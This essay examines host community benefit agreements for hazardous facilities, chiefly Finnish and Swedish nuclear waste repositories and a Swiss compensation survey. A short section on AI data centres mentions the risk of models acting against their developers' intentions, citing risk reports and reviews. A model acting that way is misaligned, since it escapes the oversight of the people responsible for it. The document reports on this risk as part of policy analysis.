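# Host community benefit agreements for hazardous facilities and what they suggest for sharing AI risk

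## What is a host community benefit agreement, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A host community benefit agreement, or host agreement, is a negotiated deal that gives a town, municipality or Indigenous nation money, services or rights in connection with a facility on its land. The facility is usually something that most people want to exist but few want nearby, such as a landfill, a chemical plant, a mine or a nuclear waste store. In return for living beside it, the host community might receive a yearly fee, a new water main, a guarantee on house prices, or the right to send in its own inspectors. Finnish and Swedish municipalities have negotiated such deals over nuclear waste repositories, and some towns now negotiate them over data centres that run AI.

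American planners and lawyers worked out the theory behind these agreements in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when developers could not find sites for facilities that nearly everyone agreed were necessary.

### The siting problem

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would soon need as many as 125 new hazardous waste sites, and expected local opposition to make them very hard to find. In the next six years, developers did not get a single major site approved, according to *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste*, an article in the magazine *Resources*. Oil companies had also failed thirteen times within ten years to build a refinery in New England, according to *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983).

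Most opponents did not object to the facilities themselves. In 1979 three Massachusetts communities obtained legislation that kept hazardous waste plants out of their towns. A state survey two years later found that, even in those three places, only a tiny minority objected to the safe processing of hazardous waste in a suitable plant. Statewide, only a slightly larger share wanted no such plant anywhere in Massachusetts. The state had almost no plants of this kind when O'Hare and colleagues were writing.

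Their explanation starts with who gains and who loses. A waste plant serves factories and their customers across a whole region, while the people nearby live with its trucks, smells and risk of leaks. Been, in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?*, calls local protest "quite rational" because the benefits are spread widely and the neighbours bear the burdens. O'Hare and colleagues also credit the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups with a little at stake. A member of the large group gains almost nothing by joining the fight, since one more letter will hardly change the result and the benefit will arrive anyway if others win. People living near the site have a house and perhaps their family's health to protect, so they will give up evenings and pay a lawyer.

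The procedure favours the neighbours too. A developer has to win at every stage, whereas opponents who lose before the town board can try the state permit hearings, then the courts, then civil disobedience. If they win at any point, the developer moves on and meets the same resistance in the next town. The people who refuse each time think they have narrowly avoided a bad decision, and the region ends up with no facility.

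Two older remedies did not address this imbalance. The first was to study soils, transport and population more carefully to find the best site, but O'Hare and colleagues knew of no facility that had gone unbuilt because it lacked a technically good location. The second was to overrule the town. According to *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, about 25 American states gave themselves some power to do this for hazardous waste sites, and the usual result was fiercer and wider opposition. Such power works only if residents trust the officials who use it, and most did not.

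### The economic case for payment

If the problem is that one group gains and another loses, an obvious remedy is to transfer some of the gains to the people who lose. Suppose a facility is worth $20 to each of 1,000,000 people and costs each of 2,000 nearby residents $5,000 in noise, worry and lost property value. The gains total $20 million and the losses $10 million, so the region would be $10 million better off with the facility. It probably won't be built, though, because few people would campaign for $20, while the 2,000 residents could raise $1 million to fight it in court if each contributed a tenth of their expected loss.

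Now let each beneficiary pay a levy of $12. That raises $12 million, enough to give every resident $6,000.

| | Each beneficiary | Each resident | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facility | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Facility, no payment | +$20 | −$5,000 | +$10 million |
| Facility, $6,000 per resident | +$8 | +$1,000 | +$10 million |

The payment redistributes the gain without adding to it, as the last column shows, and so changes who has a reason to go to court. With the payment, each resident is $1,000 better off than with no facility, and each beneficiary is $8 better off.

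Any payment between $5,000 and $10,000 per resident, funded by a levy between $10 and $20, would leave nobody worse off, so $6,000 is only one possible result. The parties have to bargain over the exact amount, which is one reason the theory calls for negotiation instead of a fixed tariff. If the facility cost each resident $12,000, the total loss would be $24 million against a gain of $20 million. No levy that the beneficiaries would accept could cover that loss, so the talks would rightly fail. O'Hare and colleagues wanted a process that would stop bad projects as well as speed up good ones, a point that later enthusiasts for "overcoming" local opposition tend to leave out.

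The example also shows the difference between compensation, incentives and mitigation, which people often lump together as payment. The first $5,000 is compensation, which makes up for the harm. The remaining $1,000 is an incentive, which pays residents more than the harm in order to win their acceptance. Mitigation is money spent on reducing the harm itself, and it can be the cheapest of the three. Suppose spending $1,000 per resident on a noise barrier and a sealed loading bay cuts each resident's loss from $5,000 to $3,000. A payment of $4,000 then leaves each resident with the same $1,000 gain. The total cost is $5,000 per resident, so the levy falls to $10 and each beneficiary keeps $10 instead of $8.

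Real cases are more complicated than this in at least three ways. The first is who pays. A voluntary levy would fail for the reason Olson gave, that each beneficiary would leave it to the others. So in practice, either the developer pays and recovers the money through its prices, or a government pays out of taxes.

A second difficulty is that a host agreement can satisfy a community overall while leaving some residents much worse off. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 residents live next to the site and would lose $20,000 each, while the other 1,800 would lose about $3,300 each. The average loss is still about $5,000. A flat payment of $6,000 per resident would leave the 200 worse off by $14,000 each, but a town vote would approve the deal by a wide margin.

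Setting the compensation is also difficult, because residents have reason to overstate their losses and developers to understate them. In *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977), O'Hare proposed an auction in which communities compete to host the facility by naming the compensation they would accept. A town that asks for too much loses the facility to a lower bidder, and one that asks for too little may have to host it without adequate compensation, so each has some reason to name its real price. O'Hare thought this would solve problems of equity as well as efficiency. The equity claim is doubtful, since a poor town may ask for less simply because it needs the money more.

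### Fairness, full costs and the forms that payment takes

Winning consent is only one reason to pay, and two others would hold even if no neighbour ever filed a lawsuit.

There are two reasons to make a developer compensate a facility's neighbours. The first is fairness. People who gain from a facility should not leave its burdens with a few others who did nothing to deserve them, and payment partly corrects this. The second is that a developer who must pay for the harm will consider it when planning. Suppose a developer has two possible sites. The first is $3 million cheaper to build on but would impose $10 million of losses on its neighbours. The second, in a less populated area, would impose $1 million. A developer that pays no compensation picks the first site and saves $3 million. One that has to pay for the losses picks the second, and society is $6 million better off.

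These reasons differ in who must receive the money, more than their supporters usually admit. To affect the developer's planning, the money only has to leave the developer's account, so a fee to the state treasury would work as well as a cheque to the neighbours. Fairness requires the money to reach the people who bear the harm. Winning consent requires paying whoever can block the project, who may be neither the worst affected nor the poorest. An agreement can therefore succeed on one count and fail on the others, which makes it harder to judge whether it worked.

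Payments also differ in purpose, timing and form. Compensation remedies a harm, mitigation prevents one, and an incentive rewards the community for accepting the facility. A developer can pay before any harm occurs, for example by building a fire station before the plant opens; during it, through a fee on each tonne of waste; or afterwards, through a fund that pays for cleaning up a spill. Timing affects the town's risk, because money paid up front is safe if the company later goes bankrupt. A fee per tonne grows with the burden but gives the town a financial interest in taking more waste.

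The benefit may be cash, services or a share in control. Cash is flexible, but a town council can spend it far from the people who live near the facility. Services such as clinics, roads or free rubbish collection are harder to divert. A share in control gives residents a say in how the facility runs, through seats on a monitoring committee, access to its records, or the power to halt operations when readings pass an agreed limit. Unlike money, control addresses the worry that the operator will be careless once it has its permit. When outsiders cannot easily inspect a hazard, a modest sum with real oversight may be worth more to residents than a large sum without it.

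Massachusetts turned much of this theory into law. O'Hare and Sanderson worked for the state while it drafted its Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act, and Bacow later sat on the council the act created, so their book partly describes their own design and is not a neutral evaluation. The act gives the main roles to the developer and the host community, who must agree on mitigation and compensation. If they cannot, an arbitrator decides. The act also limits the grounds on which a community may keep a facility out, so it stops well short of a local veto, the legal power to stop a facility. Colorado, Rhode Island and Wisconsin also combined compensation with shared authority, while eight other states offered compensation but kept the power to override the host community.

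*Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* calls this approach "bartered consent" and identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that people oppose a facility mainly because some gain from it while others bear the risk. The second is that incentives and direct talks can produce voluntary consent, which is doubtful if residents see the offer as a bribe. The third is that the parties can foresee the facility's long-term effects well enough to price them before construction starts. This last assumption is reasonable for truck traffic, weaker for a landfill that may leak in forty years, and very hard to defend for waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

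O'Hare and colleagues focused on the developer and its near neighbours. They paid little attention to the regulations that protect more distant people from air and water pollution, which they did not think were at the heart of the siting problem. They assumed that the bargain would cover local harm and regulators would deal with the rest. That division is workable for a waste plant but harder to apply to AI, whose gravest danger is not confined to the area around a facility.

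### Two ways of being exposed to AI

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones now train and run AI models. Its cooling fans and backup generators make noise, its cooling system may draw on the local water supply, and its demand for electricity can lead to new power lines or higher bills in the area. This is the familiar siting problem, in which people all over the world use the models but the burdens fall on the neighbours. A host agreement can in principle deal with these burdens much as it would with a landfill's, because the people who bear them are mostly the people who would sign.

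Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Roughly everyone is exposed to it, rather than the residents of one town. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three routes to catastrophe from the August 2026 Risk Report by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. They are misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts against its developers' intentions; automated research and development, where AI takes over the work of building more capable AI; and the production of chemical or biological weapons. None of the three depends on where the computers are. A pathogen that someone designs with a model's help does not spread outward from the data centre, and a model that runs in one building can run in many others.

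The size of that risk is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published two reviews of Anthropic's report. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed on balance that the risk from misalignment in the company's July models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR had much greater access to private data. It again judged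 catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

"Low" here describes one company's models at one date. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can yet confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months, because the field has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, with anything like today's methods. That forecast is about a future system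 and METR's judgement is about existing ones, so both can be right. On either view, a family living beside the data centre faces the same catastrophic risk as a family on another continent, but also has to live with the noise.

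## How did Finland and Sweden win local consent to nuclear waste repositories?

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Finland and Sweden plan to seal theirs in canisters and leave it permanently in tunnels deep in the bedrock. Few things are harder to place than such a repository, which is both a nuclear facility and a waste site. But the municipal council of Eurajoki, on Finland's west coast, accepted one in January 2000, and the council of Östhammar, on Sweden's east coast, accepted another in October 2020.

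In both countries, the municipal council could veto the repository, the municipality had negotiated benefits before the vote, and it had hosted nuclear reactors for decades. Any of these facts might explain why the councils agreed, and because the two places share all of them, it is hard to tell how much the benefits mattered.

### Eurajoki drops its ban

Early accounts of the Finnish case praised the smooth site selection and mostly left out the payments. The details come from *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, by the political scientist Matti Kojo (2008), which reconstructs the bargaining from meeting minutes. Researchers could read those minutes only after a ruling by Finland's Supreme Administrative Court in June 2006.

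Eurajoki was at first unwilling to host a repository. Its council approved a nuclear power plant in 1973 on condition that nobody bury spent fuel in the municipality's bedrock (Kojo, *The Future of Consent Based Siting*, 2013). The plant's owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), expected at the time to have its fuel reprocessed abroad. In 1980, TVO promised in writing not to dispose of spent fuel at Olkiluoto, the part of Eurajoki where its reactors stand (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, *Community Divided*, 2010).

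Reprocessing turned out to be too expensive, so TVO began to look for a burial site in Finland. In 1985 it published a list of 102 places that deserved further study. A geological screening had produced 101 of them, and TVO added Olkiluoto separately, partly because the fuel would not have to travel far and partly because the screening method worked badly on the coast. Two years later TVO wrote to the municipality of Eurajoki that Olkiluoto would be among the sites it investigated. The municipal board noted the letter and took no position. Kojo points out that Eurajoki never volunteered for the investigations, since the law required only the landowner's permission. In 1993 the council voted to keep its ban and resolved to work to keep high-level waste out of the municipality.

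In December 1994 the council voted again and removed the ban. Earlier that year, Parliament had amended the Nuclear Energy Act to prohibit both the export and the import of nuclear waste. Finland's other nuclear operator, the state-owned Imatran Voima (IVO), had been shipping its spent fuel to the Soviet Union and later to Russia. With exports illegal, Finland had to bury its waste at home. The import ban also eased the fear that a Finnish repository would fill up with other countries' waste.

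The council also had financial reasons to consent. In the second half of the 1980s TVO was the municipality's largest employer and supplied about a third of its tax revenue. In the early 1990s Finland replaced nuclear companies' business tax with a property tax, and Eurajoki's finances suffered badly. Councillors also heard that the repository might go to a site in the neighbouring municipality, only some hundred metres from Olkiluoto, which would have left Eurajoki close to the waste but without the tax revenue. In August 1995 the municipality and TVO signed a cooperation agreement. TVO accepted the idea of compensating the municipality for proven costs caused by the company's activities, and the municipality promised to handle TVO's business objectively, competently and without delay.

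### The Vuojoki agreement and the tax settlements

The main bargaining took place in a working party that began in January 1998 and met 21 times in two years. Its nine original members were the municipal manager, four local politicians, two people from TVO and two from Posiva, the company that TVO and IVO had set up in 1995 to dispose of their spent fuel. The members agreed to limit what they told the media about their work. Their minutes are brief, and Kojo had no record of informal contacts or of what the sub-groups discussed, so some steps in this account are inference.

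Officially, the working party was looking for a use for the Vuojoki Mansion, a country house used as the municipality's old people's home since 1936. In April 1997 the municipality had no plan to replace the home. By August a new building was on the agenda of its regular liaison group with TVO, under the heading of nuclear waste. Kojo concludes that the idea of bargaining with the mansion arose between April and August. In August 1998 the municipality's negotiators decided to ask the three main party groups for a mandate. They wanted the cost of a new home, plus a moderate payment for the years 2000 to 2010, when the repository would still be in planning and generate no property tax.

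They got the home under the Vuojoki agreement of May 1999. Posiva lent the municipality €6.9 million to build it and leased the mansion, and the municipality repaid the loan out of the rent. The parties had already decided that the mansion was not much use as office space, so although the deal was formally a loan and a lease, the rent looks like compensation to the municipality. The council approved the agreement by 20 votes to 7, on condition that Posiva consider no other site. The parties signed on 26 May, and on the same day Posiva applied to the government for a decision in principle, the political approval that a Finnish nuclear project needs before it can seek a licence.

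A separate dispute over tax became entangled with these talks. In early 1999 TVO appealed against the property tax it had paid on its power plant for 1993, and at the end of the year it appealed over 1994. The appeals succeeded, and Eurajoki had to refund the money. While TVO was reclaiming the tax, its managers were discussing with the municipality how to make up the loss. The 1994 refund came to €1.19 million, and the municipality wanted a settlement before the council voted on the repository on 24 January 2000. TVO agreed to several purchases, payments and loans but refused to link them formally to the tax, because a company could not compensate a municipality for taxes that the law required. On 24 January the council approved the repository, again by 20 votes to 7.

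| What the companies provided | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Posiva's loan for the old people's home | €6.39 million | The repository |
| An addition to the same loan | €0.5 million | The 1993 tax refund |
| TVO's loan to the local ice stadium company | €0.5 million | The 1993 tax refund |
| TVO's purchase of water areas | €0.84 million | The 1994 tax refund |
| Payments into a local business fund | €0.25 million | The 1994 tax refund |
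| TVO's low-interest loan | €2.35 million | The municipality's shortage of cash |

These items add up to €10.8 million, but that total is a poor measure of what Eurajoki gained, because loans are worth less than grants of the same size and the tax settlements mostly replaced money that TVO had just taken back. Only the €6.39 million was payment for the repository in the ordinary sense.

The largest financial benefit was property tax, which was not part of the agreement. Posiva had estimated that the repository would generate up to €1.8 million of it a year, so four years at that rate would bring in more than the whole Vuojoki loan. The municipality did not have to negotiate for this tax, but it could lose it to one of the three other municipalities Posiva was studying, one of which, Loviisa, also had reactors. Kojo thinks the negotiators asked for a moderate sum partly because they could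 not be sure of their position against the other candidates. O'Hare had hoped that competition between towns would reveal the true price of hosting a facility. Finland had no formal auction, but competition may have kept the price down in much the same way.

### The safety argument that disappeared

The most troubling episode in the minutes is from March 1999, when the municipality, besides bargaining with the companies, prepared a request to the state for a higher property tax on the repository. It also wanted that tax left out of the scheme that evens out tax income between municipalities. A draft gave the increased safety risks of final disposal as the reason for the higher rate.

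TVO and Posiva objected strongly to the request, warning that it could delay their application and endanger the Vuojoki agreement. The municipality still sent it to the ministry, but removed the argument about risk after the companies commented on the draft. Kojo calls the removal an important achievement for the industry, because a warning from the future host community would have influenced the public debate about safety.

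Local supporters of the project seem to have trusted the technology and the Finnish regulator, and Kojo argues that this trust made it possible to talk about money. A draft written to win a higher tax rate may also have described the risk as greater than its writers believed, so the municipality was not necessarily hiding a danger it believed in. Still, a claim for compensation normally rests on a statement about harm, and here the negotiators dropped that statement but kept the claim after hearing from the companies that would pay.

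Eurajoki was also poorly placed to judge the risk itself. Finnish candidate municipalities could nominate members to the steering group for social science research on nuclear waste, but not to the one for technical safety studies. They had no right to commission studies with state money, and they did not want to spend their own. Eurajoki therefore relied on the companies and the regulator to assess the risk, while its negotiators were discussing old people's homes and ice rinks with the same companies.

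Opponents challenged the council's decision in court and lost. The government approved the project in December 2000, and parliament ratified the approval the next year by 159 votes to 3.

### Two Swedish municipalities bargain together

Sweden's nuclear power companies jointly own the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which is responsible for the country's spent fuel. SKB also began with geology, and by the late 1980s it had established that suitable rock was available all over the country. But its early attempts to investigate sites met angry protests. SKB staff told visitors from the UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management that the industry had not yet learned that "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to the committee's statement in nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities*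 (2026).

SKB then changed its approach. In 1992 it invited all of Sweden's municipalities to find out how a repository might affect them, according to *NWS employees visit nuclear waste facilities in Sweden during international learning trip*, a blog post from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. Eight expressed interest. SKB paid for detailed surveys of their economies and social conditions, and it ended up with two serious candidates, both of which already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar has the Forsmark power plant, and Oskarshamn, in the south, stores the country's spent fuel in pools. At one stage the Oskarshamn site looked likely to be chosen, according to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling.

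In 2007 the two municipalities approached SKB and its owners together. They wanted an agreement before SKB chose between them, so that both would get something for their years of taking part. After almost a year and a half of negotiation, the parties signed the Added Value Programme in 2009, shortly before SKB announced its choice of Forsmark. According to *Preparing for Implementation, Construction and Public Support / the Added Value Programme* (Setzman, 2014), the programme was worth up to SEK 2 billion, then about $300 million. One quarter would go to the municipality that got the repository and three quarters to the one that did not.

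Setzman, who worked for SKB, admits that many people questioned this split. It makes more sense from the position of the two mayors in 2008. Each knew that their municipality would get either the repository, its jobs and SEK 500 million, or SEK 1.5 billion and no repository. Neither had much reason to offer SKB a cheaper deal than the other, so SKB could not play them off against each other as Posiva could, at least in principle, with Eurajoki and Loviisa. The split also made the money look less like a price for taking the waste, since most of it went to the municipality without the repository. Survey experiments can test whether the appearance of a bribe reduces support.

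Although Oskarshamn lost the repository, it was still a host community for a different part of the same system. SKB planned to build the encapsulation plant there, where workers will seal the fuel into canisters before it goes to Forsmark. Oskarshamn would also keep the storage pools and SKB's research laboratories.

### What SEK 2 billion meant

The companies provided the two municipalities with projects, jobs and services, and the programme assigned each of these a value using a conversion table. Neither municipality received SEK 2 billion, or any large sum, in cash.

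| What the companies provided | Value credited |
|---|---|
| SEK 1 million spent on a project before SKB had its licences | SEK 1.1 million |
| SEK 1 million spent on a project after that | SEK 1.25 million |
| SEK 1 million of co-funding | SEK 1 million |
| One ordinary job | SEK 0.8 million |
| One SKB job | SEK 2.4 million |

The job values came from an estimate by two Swedish professors that a job is worth SEK 75,000 a year to the local economy. An ordinary job lasts a little over ten years on average, so it is worth about SEK 0.8 million in total. The programme assumed that an SKB job lasts thirty years and valued it at three times as much.

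By this method, 100 SKB jobs counted as SEK 240 million, which is 12% of the whole programme and almost half of Östhammar's share. About 210 such jobs would have used up that share without any new road or school project. These jobs may be very valuable to a small municipality. But SKB needed staff somewhere anyway, so locating them in Östhammar could cost its owners far less than the credited amount. In a 2009 notice, *Continuing cooperation with two municipalities*, SKB wrote that it would now direct many investments connected with its own operations to the two municipalities.

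The conversion rates also made ordinary spending look larger. If the companies had met the full target through projects alone, with a fifth before the licences and the rest afterwards, they would have spent about SEK 1.64 billion. The headline figure is best read as a ceiling on benefits as the programme defined them. It isn't directly comparable with Eurajoki's €6.9 million, because neither figure measures what the companies gave up.

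The projects were mostly modest and practical. Östhammar got a technology and energy college, entrepreneurship lessons in its primary schools, and a feasibility study for a hotel. SKB set up a subsidiary to guarantee bank loans for local firms in both municipalities. The companies also agreed to advance money to the national transport agency to improve the main road from Östhammar to Uppsala, if SKB received permission to build. This could bring the work forward by five to ten years. In Oskarshamn, the programme supported a business incubator, courses for nuclear engineers and studies of the harbour.

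SKB's chairman, vice chairman and chief executive and the mayors of the two municipalities made up the steering committee that decided which projects went ahead. The municipalities could propose ideas, but the company held three of the five seats. Each project had to serve the interests of both sides. The committee gave the mayors a say over benefits but no control over the repository's operation or safety.

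### Money for expertise, and a vote eleven years later

Swedish municipalities could find out more about the repository plans than Finnish ones could. The Swedish Nuclear Waste Fund, which pays for dealing with the waste, also paid for candidate municipalities to inform residents and build up their own expertise. Kojo lists this funding among the main differences between Östhammar and Eurajoki, along with the fact that Finnish municipalities did not consult independent experts. The power companies paid for the local benefits, known as the Added Value Programme, directly rather than through the fund. The money that Östhammar officials used to examine SKB's plans critically was therefore separate from the money for the college and the road.

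Sweden's local veto was slightly weaker than Finland's. Finnish law explicitly bars a project without a favourable statement from the local council. Swedish municipalities also have a veto, but Swedish scholars have doubted whether it would hold if the national government badly wanted a project. This was not tested in Östhammar, where the council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020.

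Östhammar's council voted eleven years after the Added Value Programme was signed, so it did not trade its vote for immediate payment. But money still depended on the vote. The agreement made only 20% of the value available before SKB had its licences, with the remaining SEK 1.6 billion to follow. A refusal in Östhammar would have put that sum at risk for both municipalities, and Oskarshamn stood to lose three quarters of it. Negotiating jointly had protected the two from being played off against each other, but it also gave Oskarshamn a large stake in whether Östhammar's council used its veto.

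Setzman advises other countries to avoid discussing compensation, especially in the early stages. Admitting that a project requires compensation, Setzman argues, suggests that it will bring only harm, and talk of money then distracts from the project itself. The advice is plausible and fits the Swedish sequence, in which years of studies and public meetings came before any agreement on benefits. But it comes from a company with a repository to build, and it would also suit a developer that wanted to pay less, because a municipality has less bargaining power once it has accepted a project in principle.

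### Dependence or familiarity?

There are two main explanations for why nuclear communities accept waste that other places refuse. The British social scientist Andrew Blowers introduced the term "nuclear oasis" around 1990 for remote places that depend on a nuclear employer. In this explanation, familiarity plays a part, but residents accept more waste mainly because they are economically weak and the industry is strong. The rival explanation, "industry awareness", comes from the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD. It holds that people who have lived with nuclear plants understand the industry and have made it part of local culture, so a repository can even become a source of pride. The agency exists partly to assist the development of nuclear energy, which is a reason to be cautious about its preference for the more flattering explanation.

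The best evidence on ordinary residents comes from a postal survey in June 2008, eight years after Eurajoki's council vote. *Pride-effect in a nuclear community* (Kojo and Kari 2010) reports that 42% of respondents in Eurajoki agreed with burying waste from TVO and Fortum (IVO's successor) at Olkiluoto, while 36% disagreed. Respondents were far more divided than the council, which had voted 20 to 7. The survey had only 245 respondents from Eurajoki and a response rate of about 20%, and it probably missed some poorer residents.

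People who thought the repository improved Eurajoki's image, or their own satisfaction with living there, were the most likely to support it. Kojo and Kari found a correlation of 0.46 between support and the perceived effect on Eurajoki's image, compared with 0.30 for economic development and 0.27 for employment (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). They took this as support for the industry awareness explanation over the nuclear oasis one.

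Kari (2020), in *First of its Kind*, reports the same survey's figures on a related question, whether the repository should expand to take more waste from its existing owners.

| Residents' opinion | Correlation with accepting expansion |
|---|---|
| Finnish bedrock is a safe place for nuclear waste | 0.66 |
| Olkiluoto should get another reactor | 0.64 |
| The repository makes the area a more satisfying place to live | 0.59 |
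| Posiva is trustworthy on risk | 0.58 |
| Having accepted reactors, the municipality had a duty to accept the waste | 0.50 |
| The authorities are trustworthy on risk | 0.33 |

The table shows that belief in safety and trust in the company were closely associated with acceptance, but it cannot show which came first. Someone who has already accepted a repository has a motive to believe that it is safe and that the area is a pleasant place to live.

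The low figures for jobs and economic growth are also weaker evidence than they seem. About two thirds of residents expected the repository to help employment and the local economy. Because many opponents shared this expectation with supporters, it does little to distinguish the two groups, even if it mattered to everyone. Among residents who thought the repository would harm the economy, only 10% supported it and 71% opposed it, whereas 53% of those who expected an economic benefit were in favour. Expecting a benefit may therefore have been nearly necessary for support but not sufficient. Only 24% of residents thought the economic benefits would make up for the other drawbacks.

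Other results don't fit well with the idea that economic dependence alone explains consent. Support was highest among people with high incomes and senior jobs, and lowest among those with less education and lower incomes. If economic weakness drove consent, the pattern would probably be closer to the opposite, although better-paid residents may also have had more to gain from the industry. Residents were also selective about whose waste they would take, which would presumably be less likely if the municipality simply needed the money. While 42% accepted expansion for the existing owners, only about 20% accepted it for another Finnish company, and 5% for foreign waste.

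Industry awareness does not fully explain local consent either. Most residents of the Finnish town of Äänekoski, another of the four candidates, opposed a repository despite the town's long experience of the forest industry. Kari concludes that neither explanation is enough alone, and that residents judged the project by its effect on the well-being of the whole community and by their relationship with the company.

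Another problem with using residents' attitudes to explain the decision is that residents did not make it. A few leading politicians steered the talks, and money was their top priority. The nuclear oasis account therefore describes the council's behaviour fairly well, even if it describes voters' opinions badly. Kojo and Kari also note the contrast between the politicians' priorities in the 1990s and the residents' answers in 2008.

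### How much did the payment do?

Opinion in Eurajoki was already shifting before the working party first met. Yearly polls for the Finnish energy industry asked whether burial in the country's bedrock was safe. In 1984, 17% of Eurajoki's residents thought it was and 60% thought it was not. By 1993 the two groups were equal, at 39% each. Compensation talks began only in 1998, so payment cannot have caused this early rise. Confidence was slipping again around the time the talks began, but it recovered after the national decision in 2000 and reached 53% by 2003. The industry's polls may overstate confidence, though. In 2008 its poll found that 41% thought burial safe and 34% unsafe, while the university researchers' survey the same year found 32% and 42%.

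The veto explains why the companies had to negotiate, but not why they won consent. All four Finnish candidates had the same power, and both Posiva and the ministry had considered that all four might refuse. Posiva dealt with that risk partly through its choice of site. In 1999 it reported that none of the four sites was clearly safer than the others, which left it free to choose on other grounds. Its own impact assessment had found that residents of Eurajoki and Loviisa were readier to accept the repository than those of the other two, and according to Kojo and Kari, the company preferred a host with a permissive political culture. So Posiva chose Eurajoki partly because it was likely to consent. Similarly, in Sweden, SKB began with municipalities that had expressed an interest.

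Eurajoki also differed from the community in the simple model of a siting dispute because it would still have borne risk if it had refused. It already had spent fuel in storage pools at the power plant, and after 1994 the fuel could not leave the country. Refusing would have left the waste above ground, at least until some other municipality agreed to take it. One of Posiva's managers described the choice as one between pools that would always need supervision and a deep repository that would not. This is the company's framing, and opponents could fairly answer that another site might have been found. Still, part of what the repository offered Eurajoki was a way to reduce a hazard it already had.

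I think money was a condition of the agreement in both countries more than its cause. Without the old people's home, the tax settlement and the expected property tax, Eurajoki's politicians might well have held out or let Loviisa take the project. Kojo goes further and says the negotiations were very important in winning local acceptance. Neither case shows whether payment can persuade a community that distrusts the developer, has no history with the industry and could refuse without keeping the waste, because the companies moved towards places where that was not necessary.

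### Where the two projects stand in late 2026

Finland's government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva applied in December 2021, and the ministry extended the deadline for the regulator's opinion in stages from the end of 2023 to June 2026. The regulator, STUK, published a favourable assessment in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

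Posiva has not yet buried any spent fuel. It began drilling the first deposition hole, which will hold a canister, in late August 2026, according to World Nuclear News's *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). STUK must still inspect the facility before it can open, and Posiva has given no opening date. In June the head of TVO hoped it would start at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027, according to Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters and runs to the end of 2070, though Posiva expects to keep operating into the 2120s. It will then close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the Finnish state.

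Sweden is about a decade behind Finland. The government gave SKB permission to build in January 2022, a court granted the environmental permit in October 2024, and construction at Forsmark began in 2025. The repository should be ready for waste in the 2030s and will eventually hold 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel in around 6,000 canisters, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Sweden breaks ground on repository to bury radioactive waste*.

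The delay also affected the host communities. In 2009 SKB expected to make most of the added-value investments between 2010 and 2025, with the larger share coming after the government granted permission, which it did in 2022. By 2014 the money set aside for the years before licensing was on course to run out too early, and the parties had to adjust the terms.

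## Does offering money make people more willing to accept a hazard?

Researchers can't rerun the votes in Eurajoki and Östhammar without the old people's home or the Added Value Programme, but they can approximate that comparison by surveying people about the same facility with and without a payment. The best-known attempt took place in Wolfenschiessen, a farming municipality in central Switzerland, where payment seemed to halve support.

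### The Wolfenschiessen survey

Nagra, the company Swiss waste producers set up to dispose of radioactive waste, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste in Mount Wellenberg. The site was close to Wolfenschiessen's main housing area, according to *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a case study of the project. For *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996), Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, without mentioning money, and 50.8% said yes.

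They then asked the same people again, this time with a yearly payment of between $2,175 and $6,525. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, from about 155 of the 305 people surveyed to about 75. So at least 80 residents, more than half of those who had agreed to host the waste without payment, no longer agreed when offered money.

When Frey and colleagues made a higher offer to people who had refused compensation for accepting a hazard, one person changed their mind. Asked for their reasons, 83.2% of the refusers said they could not be bribed, and only 4.9% said the sum was too small.

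Fear of the repository can't explain these answers. Someone who would accept the waste without payment should also accept it for $2,175, unless the money itself puts them off or the second question changes how they think about the repository.

### Bribes and civic duty

Frey and colleagues offered two explanations. One is the bribe effect, in which support falls because people refuse to be seen as having sold their approval. A resident who says yes without payment looks public-spirited, but if money is offered, the company can appear to have bought that answer. Some residents then say no to protect their reputation or self-respect, even though they think no worse of the repository.

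Offering money may also weaken people's sense of civic duty to accept a hazard, an effect called crowding-out. Switzerland has to put its nuclear waste somewhere, so residents may feel obliged to accept it if their area is suitable. An offer of money can lead them to judge the decision by whether they personally benefit instead. If the payment is worth less to them than the sense of duty it displaced, they will refuse.

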